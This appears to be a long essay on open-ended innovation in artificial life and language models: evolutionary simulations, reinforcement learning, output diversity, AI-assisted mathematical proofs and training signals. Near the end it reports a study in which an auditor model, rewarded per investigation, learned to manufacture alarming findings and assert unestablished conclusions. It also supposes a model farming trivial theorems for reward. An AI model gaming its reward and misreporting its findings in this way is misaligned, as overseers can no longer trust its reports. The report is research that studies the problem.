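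3. *Parents must be able to have offspring more complex than themselves.* Many simulations before Tierra gave every individual a fixed set of genes, each with a fixed set of versions, so no descendant could ever have more. Von Neumann's solution was to use the inherited information twice, as instructions for building the offspring and as a text to copy into it. Cells do the same. Organisms can also become more complex by merging, a route that artificial life researchers have explored much less.

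4. *Mutations must often lead to other viable individuals.* Ordinary machine code fails here, because almost any random change produces a program that doesn't work. Ray designed a more tolerant language for Tierra for this reason. The Avida populations that could earn a reward only for EQU had a related problem, since nothing favoured the programs that were partway there.

5. *Something must keep driving change.* Selection stops producing novelty once a population has adapted, unless the conditions for success keep changing. In nature they do, largely because other species evolve and organisms alter their surroundings. The rewards in Lenski and colleagues' Avida experiments stayed the same throughout.

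Taylor claims that these five requirements are jointly sufficient, but nobody has demonstrated this with a system that clearly meets all five and then keeps innovating. The claim is also hard to refute, because a system that stalls may have missed a requirement, such as a rich enough medium or a lasting drive. The list is therefore more useful for diagnosing failures than for building a system that keeps innovating.

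### A comparison with living bacteria

Laboratory bacteria are a useful comparison because they too evolve in a simple, nearly constant environment. In 1988 Richard Lenski, who later led the Avida study, started twelve populations of *E. coli* from almost identical cells. Every day, his team moved 1% of each culture into fresh medium with a little glucose, where the bacteria went through six or seven generations before the glucose ran out. The team also froze samples at regular intervals so that they could later let descendants compete with their ancestors.

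In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski used 50,000 generations of these data to compare two curves. If w is fitness relative to the ancestor, t is the number of generations, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each curve, the curves are

w = 1 + at/(t + b)  (a hyperbola, which never exceeds 1 + a)

w = (1 + bt)^a  (a power law, which has no ceiling)

The power law fitted better. It also predicted later measurements more accurately when the researchers fitted both curves to only the early data. By 50,000 generations the bacteria were about 1.7 times as fit as their ancestor. The power law has no ceiling, but progress still slows greatly, and it predicts that the bacteria would be only about 4.7 times as fit as their ancestor after 2.5 billion generations.

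The most striking novelty came after more than 30,000 generations, when just one of the twelve populations went beyond growing better on glucose and began to feed on citrate. The medium had always contained citrate, but *E. coli* normally can't use it as food when oxygen is present. In this population, a gene that lets citrate into the cell was copied to a position where it is active in the presence of oxygen. When the researchers restarted evolution from frozen samples, later samples were more likely than early ones to evolve the ability again. Earlier mutations had evidently made it easier to evolve, much as they had for EQU.

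So evolution can continue in a fixed environment for as long as people are able to observe it. But one major innovation among twelve populations in over 30,000 generations is slow. The bacteria also began with more than 4,000 genes, produced by billions of years of evolution, whereas Tierra began with 80 instructions. A search that starts with so much has more to recombine and reuse, which is relevant to language models because they start from a great deal of human knowledge.

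### How to measure open-endedness

Geb disappointed observers even though it passed a formal test based on evolutionary activity statistics. Mark Bedau introduced this method in 1992, and Bedau, Emile Snyder and Norman Packard used it in 1998 to classify evolving systems. Researchers first choose components to follow, such as genes or whole genotypes. Each component has a counter that rises as long as the component survives.

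Components that last much longer than expected by chance have presumably survived because they are useful. Researchers estimate how long components would last by chance by comparing the system with a neutral version, in which births and deaths continue but fitness makes no difference. A system belongs to the highest class if significant new components keep arriving while either their diversity or their average activity grows without limit, as appears to happen in the fossil record.

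Suppose that a new variant appears every 20 generations and never dies out, while no variant in the neutral version lasts more than 15 generations. After 100 generations there are five variants, with counts of 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 and an average of 60. After 200 generations there are ten, with an average of 110. Diversity and average activity both rise forever, so this world passes the test, even though its variants could be the strings A, AA, AAA and so on, each in its own protected place.

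Researchers have built systems that expose this weakness. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley developed a series of toy models until one showed unbounded activity, but called the success "underwhelming" and inferred that open-ended evolution must involve something more. In *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) describe a simple model by Arend Hintze that endlessly produces new entities that are all statistically much alike. In *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) add that the choice of components is arbitrary and that the statistics don't detect when an old component acquires a new function.

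Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, take a different approach and define open-endedness relative to an observer. The observer watches a system's outputs and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting output number T after seeing the first t outputs. The system is open-ended for that observer if its outputs are both novel and learnable:

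- Novel means that harder outputs are always still to come. For every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnable means that seeing more outputs always helps. Whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

A television that shows random noise is not open-ended, because once the observer knows the statistics of the noise, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels is novel, but it is not open-ended either, because past channels do not help the observer predict the next.

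These conditions rule out pure noise, but a running tally of coin tosses can still satisfy them. Suppose output T is the number of heads minus the number of tails after T tosses. For someone who has seen the outputs up to t, the best prediction of output T is output t. The expected squared error is T − t, the number of tosses in between.

| Outputs seen | Error for output 10 | Error for output 20 | Error for output 30 |
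|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 26 |
| 8 | 2 | 12 | 22 |

However far the table continues, errors increase along every row, so the outputs are novel, and decrease down every column, so they are learnable. The coin is therefore open-ended for an observer who measures squared error, although nobody would call it inventive. Hughes and colleagues let the observer choose an error measure that reflects what is interesting. An observer who cared only about the size of each step would find nothing new in the coin, since every step has size one. What counts as innovation thus depends largely on the measure chosen.

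Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on what the observer knows. An appendix to *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Someone who already knew perfect play would never find its strategies new, while an average player would eventually be unable to learn from them. Once researchers choose an observer, they can test whether a system meets the definition, for example by asking people to predict its outputs. Hughes and colleagues also allow a system to be open-ended for a limited time.

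By this definition, they argue, models trained on a fixed body of data are not open-ended, because an observer who can model the data will eventually find nothing new. They acknowledge that the data are not entirely fixed, since developers periodically retrain models on new data. They still think the ingredients for open-ended AI are now in place. Unlike evolutionary programs like Tierra, a language model can suggest sensible variations and has learned a good deal about what people find interesting.

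### Recent systems

Hash Chemistry is a family of models, started by Hiroki Sayama, designed to give evolution a space of possibilities that it cannot exhaust. In *Hash Chemistry*, Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) study a version in which each square of a grid is either empty or holds one of many types (1,000 in the standard setup). Any connected patch of filled squares counts as an individual. The program picks two filled squares at random and scores their patches with a hash function, a formula that assigns an essentially arbitrary number to a pattern of any size. It then copies the higher-scoring patch over the other, with some random deaths and mutations.

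Patches can grow, and the number of possible patterns rises steeply with their size. A row of ten squares can hold 1,000^10, or 10^30, different patterns. Packard and colleagues had noted that in the original version, unlike in nature, the designer fixes the scoring rule in advance. In the newer version, though, a high score does not guarantee success, because patches also interfere with each other.

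On grids up to about 300 squares wide, patches still averaged only two or three squares after 20,000 steps. The number of different patterns that had copied themselves kept rising, with no clear sign of levelling off, but this is a weak kind of novelty. With 1,000 types, about 20 billion patterns of three connected squares are possible, so a run could keep finding new ones for a very long time without producing a new kind of pattern.

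On most of the larger grids, however, from 320 to 400 squares wide, patches grew explosively in at least half the runs, and a single structure of tens of thousands of squares came to dominate. The program picks squares rather than patches, so a patch with 1% of the filled squares takes part in about 2% of the contests. Larger patches therefore get more chances to copy themselves and grow. On small grids, the edges cut off growing patches before this could happen. When Horiguchi and Sayama joined opposite edges, so that the grid had no boundary, one structure took over in 29 of 30 runs, even on the small grids. This is self-reinforcing growth without divergence, because one structure crowds out the rest.

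Changing how patches compete worked better than adding space. In one set of experiments, patches competed only with others nearby, and the outcome of some contests depended on which two patterns were competing, as in rock-paper-scissors, so no pattern could beat all the others. Both changes made it more likely that a population would establish itself. Patterns were most varied when about 40% of contests were of this kind. When all of them were, patches stayed small and simple. These results support Taylor's view that interactions between organisms help keep evolution going, but also show that more interaction isn't always better.

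Novelty can also occur without gains in complexity or adaptation. Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria (2024), in *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System*, followed a population of digital cells that form multicellular groups. They identified ten distinct body forms, some with separate life stages, over about 20,000 generations of cells. Novelty, complexity and adaptation were only loosely related and sometimes moved in different directions, so a rise in one is weak evidence of a rise in the others.

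López-Díaz and colleagues propose a measure that does not require choosing genes or organisms to count. It is zero for pure noise and for a system that settles into one repeating pattern, and it rises when a system moves through several long-lasting patterns. They tested it on networks of 100 on-off switches. Networks with fixed rules scored close to zero in the long run, while those that occasionally switched between sets of rules scored much higher in some settings. They present the measure as a sign of one aspect of open-endedness, and a network could score well without ever acquiring a new part.

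### Whether any system has escaped the plateau

Geb has avoided the plateau in activity statistics, and small Hash Chemistry grids have so far avoided it in the number of distinct patterns. Neither has kept producing things that are new in kind, which is the standard that matters most for the comparison with life. Taylor describes the ideal as a system so interesting that its creator does not want to switch it off, and knew of none in 2015. Horiguchi and Sayama still treat truly open-ended artificial evolution as a goal for future research.

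The simplest explanation would be a lack of computation. Ray did much of the development work on a laptop that ran about 12 million Tierra instructions an hour. Even Standish's run of 6 billion instructions is more than 30 orders of magnitude smaller than Cotra's estimate of the computation evolution required. A Tierra instruction isn't equivalent to an arithmetic operation, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. So these experiments can't rule out that variation, inheritance and selection would be enough on the scale of a planet.

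These experiments do give reasons to doubt that computation alone is enough. The Avida experiment offered only nine rewards, and running it longer would not have added more. Complexity in Geb levelled off when only one of its two limits was raised, and grew very slowly when both were. In Hash Chemistry, more space often let one structure take over. Stanley and colleagues also find that even sophisticated evolutionary algorithms stop producing new things fairly quickly. These systems were limited mostly by what their environments offered and how organisms affected one another, which a faster computer would not change.

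Using a language model to propose the changes, as in the program search described earlier, helps with two of the problems Taylor identified: a medium that is too poor and unproductive mutations. But it does not by itself provide a continuing drive, and a model trained on a fixed set of tasks could run out of rewards, as Avida's programs did.

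## Variation: whether trained models produce ideas beyond their data

A search can select only among the candidates it generates. In Tierra and Avida, random copying errors produced the candidates. A trained language model generates far better ones because its training data contain many solutions that people have found. But the same data might confine it to variations on what people already know.

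### How a language model produces variants

The software that runs a language model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model has calculated. A setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens come up, and raising it gives more variety and more mistakes. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, a temperature of 2 changes these to about 52%, 28% and 20%, and a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 91%, 7% and 2%.

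Reasoning models write long intermediate text before they answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can try one approach, find a contradiction and try another. Agents can also run code or look things up, which adds the results to their input.

The variations a trained model produces are much better informed than random mutations. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible sequences of 20 tokens, and hardly any of them are working programs, yet the programs current models write usually run. But a model gives a good idea a low probability if it looks unlike anything in the training data, a bias that random mutation doesn't have.

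In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi think this drawback is a real limit. They use three categories from the philosopher Margaret Boden. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploratory creativity finds new things within an existing style or theory, and transformational creativity changes the style or theory itself, as non-Euclidean geometry did. They accept that AI agents can do the first two, but argue that a system that samples from a model of human language can't go beyond the ways of thinking in that language.

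The argument that trained models can't produce ideas beyond their data is weaker than it looks. Sampling can in principle produce any sequence of tokens, and reinforcement learning changes the probabilities according to results, whether or not the output resembles human text. Only measurement can show how far models get from their data in practice.

### Original ideas and possible ceilings

In the 2025 debate described earlier, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen distinguished between forming an idea independently, or "originarily", and copying it from someone else. An idea formed independently need not be new to the world, since someone can reinvent a known theorem without help. Children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word to the concept. Benson-Tilsen thinks language models don't learn this way, and that the ability to form ideas independently is what matters for AGI.

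The distinction is hard to apply to a model trained on much of the internet, because an idea in its output may already have been in its data. Researchers can avoid this problem by training models on restricted knowledge, which a later section covers.

In the debate, Demski focused on how training methods limit what a model can do. A model trained only to predict human text can at best do what people can write down in quantity. Training on human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, which is usually more than they can produce. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers needs neither human examples nor human ratings, so Demski described two candidates for a higher limit.

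The *deductive closure* of human knowledge is everything that follows from what people already know. If one paper shows that A implies B and another, in a different field, shows that B implies C, then "A implies C" is in the closure even if nobody has noticed it. The *inductive closure* adds whatever can be inferred from patterns. Someone who sees that a function turns 2 into 7 and 5 into 16 might guess that it multiplies by 3 and adds 1. Demski cites an experiment in which language models trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write its code. A system could also alternate between deduction and induction, deducing consequences from its guesses and then making new guesses from those consequences.

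These closures are so large that they barely limit what a model can produce. The deductive closure of the axioms of mathematics contains every theorem that anyone will ever prove from them, so the practical limit in mathematics is how far a search can get within the closure. Outside mathematics the limit is more definite, because reasoning alone cannot supply the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

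### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If any part of current training takes models beyond their data, it is probably reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about whether it adds abilities or only sharpens those of the base model (the model before reinforcement learning).

Most of the evidence uses a measure called pass@k, which is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

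pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In a hypothetical test of ten problems, the base model has a 5% chance of solving each. After reinforcement learning, the model has a 90% chance of solving six of them and no chance of solving the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 18 | 60.3% | 60.0% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful for getting one answer, but the base model can solve more of the problems. To estimate pass@k, researchers usually make n attempts, more than k, and count the c successes. The estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For example, one success in ten attempts gives a pass@5 of one half.

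Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one or a few attempts at a problem, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights could solve about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version could. In another experiment, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved in 256 attempts fell. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could.

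A model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had answered correctly. They found at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 school-level problems and for five of six problems from a much harder competition set. Guessing is even less plausible in programming, where a solution has to pass every test.

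The pattern also appears in agents, which is more surprising because tool use is much rarer than mathematics in pretraining data. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their released versions on three sets of agent tasks. A simple program helped the base models call tools. On a shopping simulation, the 31-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 4 solved over 85% of tasks within 128 attempts before post-training and 56% after. The share of tasks it never solved rose from 12.4% to 44%, while the share it solved every time rose from zero to 26%. The base model overtook the released one after about three attempts per task. The 4-billion-weight base model still hadn't overtaken its released version after 128.

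These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the developers haven't published their full training recipes and Oh and colleagues switched off extended reasoning for their main results. Oh and colleagues also found that part of the loss is avoidable. When they ran reinforcement learning themselves and raised the temperature on tasks that were hard for the model, the model lost less coverage and its first-attempt accuracy also improved.

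Replies to Yue and colleagues began to appear within months. ProRL, a 2025 project, trained for much longer and reported that its model could solve some problems that the base model had failed even with extensive sampling. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new composite abilities by making the individual steps more reliable. The arithmetic makes this plausible. If a solution takes ten steps and each succeeds half the time, about one attempt in 1,000 works. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, about one in three does. This could be called sharpening, since the model could already do each step some of the time, but the ability to complete the whole task was practically absent before.

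The clearest evidence for new abilities comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). They trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language, so they knew exactly what was in its training data. The model learned rules for shortening strings of letters, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". It then had to reduce long strings to a single letter, and was rewarded only for getting that letter right. In the harder problems, a solution using only the original rules exceeded the output limit.

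Even with 1,024 attempts, the base model solved only 17.5% of 80 test problems and none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts, using shortcuts it had invented. For example, the two rules above turn "bae" into "bc" and then "a", so the model could replace "bae" with "a" in one step. Early successes mostly used the original rules. Shortcuts that combine a sequence of rules into one step became more common than the rules themselves only after about 12,500 rounds of training.

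Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried a simpler method that keeps the successful attempts and trains the model to imitate them. The model improved faster at first and then stalled. A successful attempt may contain invalid steps that happened to do no harm, and imitation copies these too. Reinforcement learning also compares successes with failures, which makes steps that are common in failed attempts less likely. The main result held when the team trained an ordinary language model to simplify logic circuits. Some of the shortcuts also worked on a kind of problem that had never required them in training.

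Nobody gave the model these shortcuts, so this is real innovation on a small scale. It depended on easier problems, which made up 60% of the training mixture and let the model earn rewards before it had any shortcuts. Simpler logic functions played the same role in the evolution of EQU in Avida.

Other experiments show that reinforcement learning can fail when a model rarely produces the rewarded output. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for about 40 training steps, then learned to produce it reliably. A model that started at about 0.5% never learned to do so.

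Partial credit can overcome this. Clay and colleagues found that models could learn behaviour they had almost never shown if the reward rose as they got closer to it. But the researchers scored closeness by comparing each output with the correct quotation, and in mathematics they gave partial credit for reaching parts of a known solution. So reinforcement learning can instil new behaviour, but in these cases the person who wrote the reward already had the answer.

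The same reservation applies to training with a teacher. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points. Each model then went through three rounds in which it first trained on written solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of its ability, then continued with reinforcement learning. This raised the share by 9.8 points. The method needed few examples, but the new reasoning came from outside the model.

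Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the dispute has no general answer because the effect depends on what the base model can already do:

- If it sometimes produces whole solutions, reinforcement learning makes them more common.
- If it can do every step but rarely combines them, reinforcement learning may teach the combination, provided that some complete solutions turn up during training.
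- If it lacks some of the steps, it probably needs other training before reinforcement learning can help.

In Qu's experiments with small models, some models could carry out every step reliably but still failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution. A modest amount of training on examples that combined the steps fixed this.

This fits the evidence better than either extreme. It also means that reinforcement learning could greatly extend a model's abilities if each new ability brings slightly harder problems within reach, but progress would stop wherever the next problem is too far from anything the model can do. How far apart the problems are depends on who or what supplies them.

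### Loss of diversity

Yue and colleagues measured narrowing on problems with right answers, but models also tend to repeat themselves when there are many good answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests. Each model often gave similar answers when asked repeatedly, and different models often gave similar answers to one another, sometimes with long passages in the same words. In the best-known example, 25 models each answered a request for a metaphor about time 50 times. According to the paper, the answers fell into two main groups, time as a river and time as a weaver.

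*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) repeated the experiment on metaphors for time with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers, but the rest used a wide range of less common images, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. Time was also an unusually favourable topic for finding similar answers, since it produced some of the least varied metaphors of the 12 topics tested.

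Their main objection was that Jiang and colleagues had compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to look different. Among pairs of answers to the same request that expressed clearly different ideas, 20% to 32% counted as highly similar on the original scale. Answers to the same request were still two to three times as likely as these pairs to count as highly similar, so some real repetition remains. Neither team collected answers from people, so these data don't show whether a crowd of human writers would give more varied answers.

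In a search for new ideas, similarity between models may matter more than repetition within one. If most rival companies' models produce the same idea, asking all of them adds less variety than their number suggests, which makes them a weaker substitute for the parallel lineages that evolution has. More variety is fairly easy to get, at least for metaphors. About 85% of the answers that committed to a single image used a river, so ten random draws from that pool would include something else about 80% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues also raised the measured diversity just by changing the prompt. It is harder to recognise which of the unusual answers is worth keeping. Whether variety survives when models train on the output of earlier models is a question about accumulation.

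### The mathematical results of 2026

In the 2025 debate, Demski gave two examples of language models' weakness on new problems, though results from 2026 have since made both out of date. Models were reliable on textbook category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, but made basic mistakes as soon as a question departed from the textbook. When asked to prove a new theorem, they typically produced a plausible proof with the conclusion hidden among its assumptions.

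Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so the maximum should grow like n^(1+ε), with ε shrinking to zero as n grows. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing sets of points for which ε stays above a fixed positive number. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version in which ε is about 6 × 10^-38, which is tiny but enough to refute the conjecture because it does not shrink as n grows.

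The points of a square grid correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. This number system has degree 2, which roughly means that each number has two components. The model used a sequence of number systems whose degree grows without limit, and projected points from them onto the plane. It had written in its reasoning that the enormous degree might be "a source of possible counterexamples" rather than just a nuisance.

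Alon and colleagues identify the growing degree as a new ingredient. Most of the other ideas have precedents, and mathematicians had already used infinite sequences of number systems in coding theory and sphere packing. Perhaps most experts believed the conjecture, which may be why they had not combined these tools to try to disprove it. The new contributions were therefore the result and a new use of known methods.

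People contributed little until the proof existed. In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Sawin (2026) credits Lijie Chen with using the model and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney with checking its work. The model generated the mathematics in one go, and people then improved the presentation with another AI system's help. Nine mathematicians, including Sawin, later simplified the argument, part of which was more complicated than necessary. Sawin's paper builds on the argument to obtain an explicit exponent.

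The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn several numbers into several others. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point, and the map can be reversed locally wherever the determinant is not zero. The conjecture was that the whole map can be reversed if the determinant is the same non-zero constant everywhere. In July 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional map whose determinant is −2 everywhere but which sends three different points to the same place, so it can't be reversed.

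Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz note in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that the announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with the work that led to the map. Anyone can check the example in minutes, but finding it is much harder. Terence Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, that a map of this size would normally have to satisfy more than 1,300 equations at once, so brute force was very unlikely to find it.

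The new result here was a single counterexample, and the concepts that explain it came afterwards. Tao's account starts from the fact that a cubic polynomial with three different roots can be split into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways. Three different pairs of factors therefore multiply to the same cubic, and the counterexample restricts this multiplication to a three-dimensional slice. Tao still has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for why the slice has the right shape.

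The **Riemann hypothesis**, a conjecture from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026 after about six weeks of work. The human contribution was much larger in this case. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations.

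Claude worked out how long the chain had to be and, by Alpöge's account, supplied the crucial steps. Alpöge, who is not yet an expert in some of the mathematics Claude used, wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and the machine-written draft in ordinary mathematical language ran to more than 250,000 pages. The result and the method are certainly new, though the basic strategy came from Alpöge. It will be hard to say whether the proof contains new concepts until people understand it.

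### What remains of the sceptics' distinction

A model that finds a previously unknown counterexample can't have copied it, so the claim that language models only repeat their data is false. Benson-Tilsen's view is more qualified, and the version that survives this objection is that proving something new is a much lower bar than thinking of a new concept that mathematicians find interesting. Asked whether AI contributions to two less famous Erdős problems had changed this assessment, Benson-Tilsen replied very little, and that they were hard to evaluate. It would be more surprising, and alarming, if mathematicians began to take many concepts directly from models' reasoning and build further theory on them.

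The 2026 results come closer to this than the two Erdős problems did. Mathematicians are already building on the unit distance argument, though what they took from it is a technique. Benson-Tilsen also allowed that even interesting new concepts might be easier to find than they seem, and so might not show much about general intelligence. That may be right, but it makes the position hard to refute.

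All three results also follow logically from existing mathematics, as anything proved from the usual axioms must. They show that models can reach conclusions that people had failed to reach for decades or, in the case of the Riemann hypothesis, for 167 years. They don't show how models would do where new ideas have to come from observation, or where no proof checker can distinguish good ideas from bad ones.

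People also chose all three problems. Franceschelli and Musolesi quote Einstein and Infeld's remark that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it. Relying on people to choose the problems may be a more serious obstacle to open-ended innovation than any lack of originality in the solutions, because a search limited to the questions people supply will end when they run out of questions.

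## Selection: where the fitness signal comes from and where it fails

Once people have chosen a problem, they need a way to judge the answers. A search keeps whatever scores well, so it can't reliably improve at anything its evaluator doesn't measure. Six kinds of evaluator matter for AI: existing text, human ratings, checkable answers, proof checkers, experiments and a model's own judgement.

### What each evaluator can reward

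Text prediction is the easiest fitness signal to obtain, because the text already exists and every token in it is a test. It rewards a model for matching what the author wrote, whether or not the author was right. Most geology textbooks from 1930 describe fixed continents, so a model that continued one with plate tectonics would have a higher loss than a model that repeated the mistake. Perfect prediction would still require more than human ability, because a model would have to predict experimental results that the scientists themselves did not know beforehand. Pretraining pushes models only weakly toward that ability, since most tokens are much easier to predict than results.

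Human ratings can reward qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as tact. Ratings take people's time, so developers usually train a second model to imitate the raters and use its scores instead. Ratings stop helping once raters can't tell which answer is better, and even before that they reward answers that only look good. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* gives a minor example. When asked why stocks are down, Claude may announce three reasons and add that the third is the one to watch. It presumably does this because a rater once liked that style, and telling it to stop makes little difference.

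Answer keys and test suites remove the need for a human rater. They can reward any method that gets the right result, including one no person would have thought of, but only on tasks whose results someone knows how to check. Someone also has to build the tasks. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) describes how trainers build a specialised practice environment for each task. For banking websites, they reproduce almost every step a customer might take. Reinforcement learning made up more than half of the training work at Scale AI, a data company, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Chetan Rane, who runs the company's work on these environments, said that models generalise from them to some extent but that there are "fundamental limitations".

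A proof checker such as Lean tests every step of a proof without needing a known answer to compare it with, so training can reward a model for proving something that nobody has proved before. Each check takes little compute. But the checker works only on problems that someone has translated into its formal language, and it can't measure whether a theorem is worth proving. A model rewarded only for correct new theorems could keep earning rewards by proving trivial ones, such as 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 2 = 4 and 3 + 3 = 6.

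Experiments can reward discoveries that reasoning alone would not produce, and they are limited only by what people can measure. But they can be slow. A computer can test thousands of short programs in an hour, while a trial of whether a drug prolongs life takes years.

A model can judge its own outputs on any subject, using only computation. Quintin Pope explains that this can work only if the model is better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones. It can then produce many outputs, score them and train on the best. How far it can improve depends on the mistakes it makes as a judge, and training can quickly lead to outputs that it misjudges.

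Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem when they trained Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. They first rewarded each investigation separately, using either a score for how concerning the findings were or a pass/fail grade. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings and to state conclusions it had not established. Training was more robust when a judge compared two investigations of the same model. The auditor also raised too many false alarms unless its training included models with no hidden behaviours. With these changes, it scored 72.7 on audit quality, against 68.0 for Anthropic's larger Opus 4.6.

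### Experiment and discernment

Steven Byrnes divides selection into experiment and discernment, which is a sense of whether ideas are plausible and coherent. Natural selection uses only experiment, mathematicians without proof checkers use only discernment, and most other research uses both.

Byrnes argues that human progress depends mostly on discernment. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, despite receiving no new data. People built all of modern mathematics in roughly this way, and their discernment improved as they worked, without an answer key to train it. Experimental scientists need a theory to decide which measurements are worth making and what the results mean, and some have made far more lasting progress per measurement than others. Evolution works without understanding, but only on problems that allow an enormous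 amount of trial and error.

Pope puts much more weight on data and computation. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* describes science as humanity's way of expanding and improving its own "training data", which gave people such a broad range of abilities. On this view, an AI would not suddenly become more general without a matching increase in the data it learned from. Byrnes thinks this absurdly implies that one could measure how far an AI had gone beyond human knowledge by adding up its laboratory datasets and training computation.

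One objection to Byrnes is that fields with little experimental feedback, such as moral philosophy and macroeconomics, are not known for steady progress. Byrnes accepts that this is partly true but thinks it's overstated.

Mathematical research supports Byrnes's view on one point. A checker can reject bad proofs but can't suggest good ones, so the searcher needs a good sense of which moves are promising. The models behind the mathematical results of 2026 must have had some of this sense. But they acquired it through huge amounts of computation, and probably through many problems with checkable answers, which is closer to Pope's view. Success may ultimately depend on discernment, even if developers have to use data to train it.

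Drug development is a better test of the bottleneck, because feedback is so slow. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach approval, even though experts choose them carefully. The number of new drugs is the number of trials multiplied by the share that succeed:

new drugs = trials × success rate

Suppose a company can afford 100 drug trials in a decade. At a 10% success rate, it gets ten drugs. An AI that always chose drugs that work would raise that to 100, which would transform medicine, but after that the company could get more only by running more trials. Better judgment could also help in other ways, such as finding a cheap laboratory test that predicts the result of a trial. Even so, the need for experiments would probably limit an AI's progress in such a field much sooner than in mathematics.

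### Why a fixed objective runs out

A fixed set of tasks loses its value for training as a model masters it. In GRPO, the method described in the first section, a group of attempts teaches the model something only if some succeed and others fail. If the model solves a task with probability p, the chance that a group of eight attempts is mixed is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is about 99% when p is one half, but only 8% when p is 99% or 1%. Most groups of attempts at nearly mastered or nearly impossible tasks therefore provide no training signal. More computation yields more attempts, but no new tasks. People currently solve this by writing harder tasks, which supplies what Taylor called a continuing drive. The alternative is an objective that gets harder as the model improves.

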